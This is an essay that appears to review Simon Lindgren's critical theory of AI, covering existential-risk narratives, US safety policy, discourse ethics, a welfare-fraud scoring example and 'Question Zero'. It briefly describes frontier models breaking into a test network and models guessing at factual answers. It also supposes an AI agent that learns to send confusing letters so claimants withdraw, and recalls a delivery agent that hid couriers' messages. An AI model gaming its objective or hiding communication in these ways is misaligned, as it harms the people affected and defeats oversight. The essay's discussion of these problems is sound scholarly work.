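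Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate social problems or a source of benefits, then reported how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

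This is strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed stock of worry. It is weaker evidence about the claim O'Sullivan and Lindgren's sympathisers care about most. Reading a few headlines isn't like years of coverage, and the experiments measured what people worry about, not how limited parliamentary time and research grants are divided. O'Sullivan says that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good by impartial calculation) have put large sums into AI safety research, and that young researchers go where the funding is. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the catastrophic narrative already shapes policy and creates "political lock-in effects", citing the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, who repeated a warning about extinction in September 2023.

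These examples show that the idea has influence, but not that it displaced attention to present harms. A grant for alignment research may come from a donor who would never have funded a study of warehouse work, and von der Leyen's Commission was then negotiating a law that also covers present harms. The claim that the idea distracts institutions is plausible but still unproven. A researcher could test it by comparing what funders and legislators did about algorithmic management or surveillance before and after extinction became a political subject in 2023.

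Another, subtler possibility is that nobody loses interest in present harms, but policy-makers come to see them as technical problems too. A survey of how concerned people are would not detect this change. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to approaches that avoid "legitimate democratic questions" and trade-offs beyond the scope of technology.

### Capable systems that nobody understands

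Lindgren and alignment researchers agree on an important point, as both object to companies releasing AI systems they do not understand. Lindgren, Ericson and Dobbe write that generative AI models are inherently inscrutable, "with nobody really understanding how they work and how they fail", and that companies are drawing the whole of society into large-scale experiments with them. The 2023 open letter similarly describes systems that "not even their creators" could understand or reliably control. The two groups fear different outcomes, however. Lindgren and his colleagues are concerned about injustice to individuals and marginalised groups, and damage to public information and democratic institutions.

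Dobbe, one of Lindgren's two co-authors, works on system safety, an engineering tradition that looks for the causes of an accident in the whole organisation around a machine as well as in its faulty parts. This approach is close to studying an assemblage, and by writing with Dobbe, Lindgren has at least indirectly associated himself with this kind of safety research.

The remark in the same passage about these systems' "poor functioning" has aged badly. O'Sullivan says that the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce he criticises, centres on extreme, hypothetical risks. In December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, since the institute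 had switched off their safeguards, no defenders were at work, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, models that can do this do not function poorly, and the risk of such an attack is no longer speculative.

Critics can therefore no longer dismiss warnings about dangerous AI by saying that the machines don't really work. O’Sullivan describes a long record of mistaken forecasts in which human-level AI is always a couple of decades away. That record is also now a much weaker reason to expect the next forecast to fail. Blix and Glimmer, themselves critics, reach a similar conclusion in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They list calling AI a scam and calling warnings of doom advertising among the habits that leave critics with "dangerously inadequate" tools for understanding what is going on.

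Models are still unreliable, though. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. A model that can break into a hardened network but guesses this often fits the complaint about inscrutability rather well. The institute's test measured what models can do when someone directs them to attack. It did not show that they would turn on their operators, so it supports the alignment argument's claims about capability much more than its claims about goals.

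Lindgren's questions about ownership become more pressing as AI systems improve, because whoever owns systems that work well gains power over workers, customers and governments. If AI worked badly, companies that overinvested in it would eventually lose money, and the rest of society might wait for the fad to pass.

### Two disputes over safety policy

American policy in late 2026 offers one case that suits Lindgren's critique and one that complicates it. In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The agreement implements voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors are meant to check are due on 31 January 2027,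 a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

Lindgren's suspicion of responsible AI applies almost unchanged to this arrangement. The companies choose their own auditors, and they can point to an improvement without giving up any control over what they build. The promise still has some value, because outside auditors may find real faults and Congress could later turn the standards into law. But a company can abandon the promise, so it is weak protection against unjust or uncontrollable systems.

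In the other case, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the people who evaluate AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

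The people who most fear catastrophe attacked a bill from Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety, for leaving the company too free. If that fear were simply the industry's ideology, they should have welcomed the bill. O'Sullivan calls Anthropic's promises "safety theatre", and in this case the safety movement was also critical.

The draft also gives Lindgren's argument some support, because it made catastrophe the threshold for blocking a model. Under that clause, the government would have had no power to stop a system whose only effect was to push down couriers' pay.

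## What Lindgren proposes instead

Lindgren proposes judging an AI system by whether the people it affects take part in making its rules. He takes this standard from discourse ethics, Jürgen Habermas's view that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in open discussion. In such a discussion, anyone may speak, question a claim or object, and only reasons should settle the outcome, not threats or rank.

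In the key passage of *Critical Theory of AI*, which Christensen quotes in *Algorithmic capitalism*, Lindgren writes that the moral architecture of algorithmic systems must be "grounded in the practical participation of those that are affected". Habermas wanted real discussions because people are poor judges of what others need, and Lindgren's "practical participation" keeps that requirement. Without it, Habermas's principle might suggest that a careful official could work out alone what people would accept, because it covers norms that meet "or could meet" with everyone's approval.

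Suppose a municipality is thinking of buying software to detect welfare fraud. The municipality pays benefits to 10,000 households, and 200 of them are cheating. The software gives every household a risk score, and officials suspend payments to the 500 with the highest scores while they investigate. If 100 of the 500 are cheating, 400 honest households lose their income for some weeks.

The municipality would first list the people affected, including the 400 households, everyone else whose records go into the scores, people who qualify for help but are too afraid to apply, caseworkers who have to act on the scores, and taxpayers. The municipality would then spell out the norms built into the software, which determine what counts as a warning sign, how many honest households officials may cut off to catch one that cheats (four, in this case), and whether payments stop before or after the investigation.

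Each group could then reject a norm by giving a reason. Claimants could reject the suspensions because their rent is due whatever the investigation finds, and taxpayers could reject a system with no checks. A cheat could object to every kind of check but would struggle to find a reason the others could share. The groups might agree that officials can use the scores to decide whom to investigate, but must keep paying until a caseworker has found evidence and heard the household's side.

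This agreement would bind the council, its caseworkers and, through the contract, the vendor. It would also bind claimants, including families who move to the town next year and had no part in the discussion, because they would have to put up with the checks. The council would therefore have to reopen the agreement from time to time. If the group can't agree, the new rule isn't valid, but perhaps nobody ever approved the old way of choosing households either. Officials still have to choose some households in the meantime, and the principle doesn't tell them how.

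A fairness auditor would check whether immigrants were overrepresented among the 400 wrongly suspended households, whereas the discussion could end the suspensions altogether. Lindgren can also use discourse ethics to argue that the delivery company in the earlier example was wrong to impose the €4 rate, because the couriers had no chance to reject it.

In their chapter of Lindgren's Handbook, Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat discuss a community that went further and built its own system. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in northern New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe spoken Māori. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read out some 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. The station kept control of the recordings and used them to train a speech recogniser.

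The project shows that a community can make useful AI without handing its data to a large company. But it is a fairly easy case for participation because the volunteers all wanted the language to flourish, whereas welfare claimants and fraud investigators have much less in common.

### Objections to participation

Christensen objects that Habermas's trust in reasoned conversation conflicts with the rest of Lindgren's theory, since Foucault holds that power shapes what people accept as reasonable. At the municipality's meeting, officials are used to discussing risk scores, while claimants know that these officials decide on their benefits. Claimants are also already under suspicion because of the word "fraud". Any agreement might only reflect the officials' power over them. Christensen thinks Lindgren should have pointed out the contradiction himself.

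Lindgren could reply by using Foucault to find what distorts the meeting and Habermas to explain why the distortion matters. Other critical theorists of AI also draw on both thinkers, including Nythamar de Oliveira in *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence*. But calling a meeting distorted requires some idea of a less distorted one, so Lindgren would have to give up the view that power determines every standard of reason. That seems worthwhile, because without a standard to judge the meeting by, he couldn't say why the claimants' agreement was worth less than it looked.

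A more practical worry is that organisers can capture a consultation. The council might invite only a charity that it funds, hold the meeting on a weekday morning and ask for comments only on the wording of its letters. Lindgren has written about a similar problem among activists. In 2024 he and Agnes Liminga studied how people talk about data activism and found two strands, one of social justice advocates and one of "established elites". When he announced the article, Lindgren wrote that this division raises questions about who is really driving the data justice agenda. His comment identifies the problem more than it offers a solution. Claimants would be better protected if they could set the agenda, choose their own representatives and veto the purchase.

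Participation is hardest to arrange for systems that affect people worldwide. A company may train a general-purpose model once and sell it in a hundred countries. Those affected include the people who wrote the training text, the workers who labelled data and people living near the data centres. Lindgren's own concept of the assemblage adds more people to this list, and his ethics requires a company to consult them too.

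Representatives are probably the only workable way to include everyone affected. Some of Lindgren's associates have begun to consider institutions on this scale. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) advised on setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Lindgren did not co-author it, and a UN forum is a long way from practical participation by everyone affected.

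### Question Zero

Even a fair discussion of a system's rules may come too late, so Lindgren also wants people to ask whether they need AI at all before they ask how to make it good. According to *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public systems, important questions often come up only after a pilot has started, when the institution has committed resources and turning back would be politically difficult.

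Lindgren and two colleagues call this Question Zero, and the blog post *AI is a choice, not a solution* (2026) words it as "should we use AI here at all, and why?" In December 2024, in *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero*, Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) accused a government-appointed commission of avoiding the question. Lindgren's research centre announced the piece under the headline "AI is not the answer, until we know the question".

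The Commission had a different starting point. In its press slides of November 2024, headed AI-kommissionen, it compared AI to the railway, electricity and the telephone, and said that AI would change everything, that Sweden was behind and that delay was dangerous. It made 75 proposals, and the industry association TechSverige, in *AI Commission raises the bar for government* (2024), urged the government to adopt the Commission's roadmap as its strategy.

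In the AI Commission's defence, the government had set its task, which the start of its roadmap describes as proposing measures to strengthen the development and use of AI in Sweden. The ministers who wrote those instructions had already answered Question Zero. The Commission did consult widely, reporting 200 meetings with 1,000 people, but a discussion about how to strengthen AI leaves little room for someone who thinks a particular use is unnecessary.

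Question Zero is also easier to ask about one purchase than about a whole country. Whether Sweden should use AI has no useful answer, but a municipality can usefully ask whether to score its welfare claimants. It may decide not to if, for example, most overpayments come from people misunderstanding a form, because it could rewrite the form instead.

Decision theory gives some independent support for asking. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) treats the expected value of using an AI system as the sum of the value of better outcomes and the value of changing how people make the decision. The second value is often negative, because the decision-maker loses more from a bad decision that people can blame on the AI than they gain in credit from a good one.

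In the welfare case, suppose officials working alone would have found 70 cheats among the 500 households they investigated, while the software finds 100, a gain of 30. If inquiries trace ten wrongful suspensions to the software, and each harms the municipality, through lawsuits and lost trust, as much as finding four cheats benefits it, the total is 30 − 40 = −10. The municipality would do better without the software, even though it finds more cheats.

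This calculation counts the costs to whoever decides, so a wrongful suspension adds to the second part only if somebody discovers it. Officials who expect claimants to keep quiet can leave that cost out. Question Zero therefore needs to be combined with participation, or the municipality can ask itself the question and answer yes. Umeå University's AI Policy Lab, which Dignum heads, presented a self-assessment tool at the university's *Responsible AI Self-assessment Workshop* (2025). The tool may help a conscientious organisation to think, but it has the same weakness because the organisation assesses its own answers.

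Neither proposal ensures that a system does what people agreed it should do. Even if the agreed rules were humane, an AI agent that the council told to reduce overpayments might learn that confusing letters make people withdraw their claims. The delivery company's agent that hid couriers' messages is a similar case. Lindgren's work contains no method for solving this alignment problem.

Question Zero offers a way to avoid the problem in some cases, since a council that can't check what an agent is doing can decline to use it. The organisers of HHAI's *Question Zero* workshop (July 2026) made a similar argument. They described the question as a "pre-deployment safety constraint" and contrasted it with later fixes such as auditing and "alignment patches". They also put withdrawal conditions and exit strategies on the agenda. The organisers included Dignum and Tucker but not Lindgren.

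But if the council decides to use the agent, it needs the later fixes too. If it refuses, it protects people only from its own systems, not from those that other organisations deploy. To protect people from an uncontrollable system built elsewhere, governments would have to ask Question Zero together and enforce the answer. The signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments were asking for something close to this, although Lindgren doesn't appear to have made the connection.

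### Critical theory inside AI research

Lindgren also wants social theory to shape research questions from the start. The reason, according to the abstract of the Umeå University talk *Beyond AI Solutionism*, is that social scientists on mixed research teams can challenge the assumption that well-built AI will fix problems "from unfair credit checks to racism and sexism". A sociologist who joins the welfare project after the software has been bought may get to study whether claimants trust it, but one who joins at the beginning can ask why people receive too much money, and that question might end the project.

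Lindgren's May 2025 seminar at Umeå University covered how to design research across disciplines without erasing the differences between them. Ericson and colleagues want analyses of class and capitalism to be part of the mainstream, partly so that feminist, anti-racist and anti-capitalist critics can unite around shared goals.

Lindgren therefore works closely with the field he criticises. Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, told the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation that the challenge is to develop systems that are "reliable, transparent and in line with human values". Ericson belongs to the responsible AI research group in Umeå's computing department. Lindgren objected to "AI first" thinking in 2023, and in 2025 the AI Policy Lab advertised its workshop with the words "Responsible AI isn't AI-first, it's people-first".

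Dan McQuillan rejects this kind of cooperation in *Resisting AI* (2022). According to Ericson and colleagues, McQuillan argues that AI has racist, sexist, colonial and capitalist roots and now intensifies exploitation by companies and states, and concludes that the whole project is tainted. McQuillan therefore considers any technique for slowing, hindering or sabotaging the use of AI legitimate. McQuillan would presumably try to stop the welfare software whatever the meeting decided, while Lindgren's principle allows claimants to accept some version of it.

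Lindgren's position accounts for Te Hiku better than McQuillan's does, because if all AI is tainted, it is hard to explain what was wrong with a speech recogniser that Māori speakers wanted and controlled. McQuillan's position has the advantage of being hard to co-opt, whereas a company or university can adopt the phrase "people-first" and still build what it had planned.

Whether that is happening in Umeå depends on how often organisations answer no to Question Zero. The AI Policy Lab could find out by recording how many organisations drop a project after using its tool.
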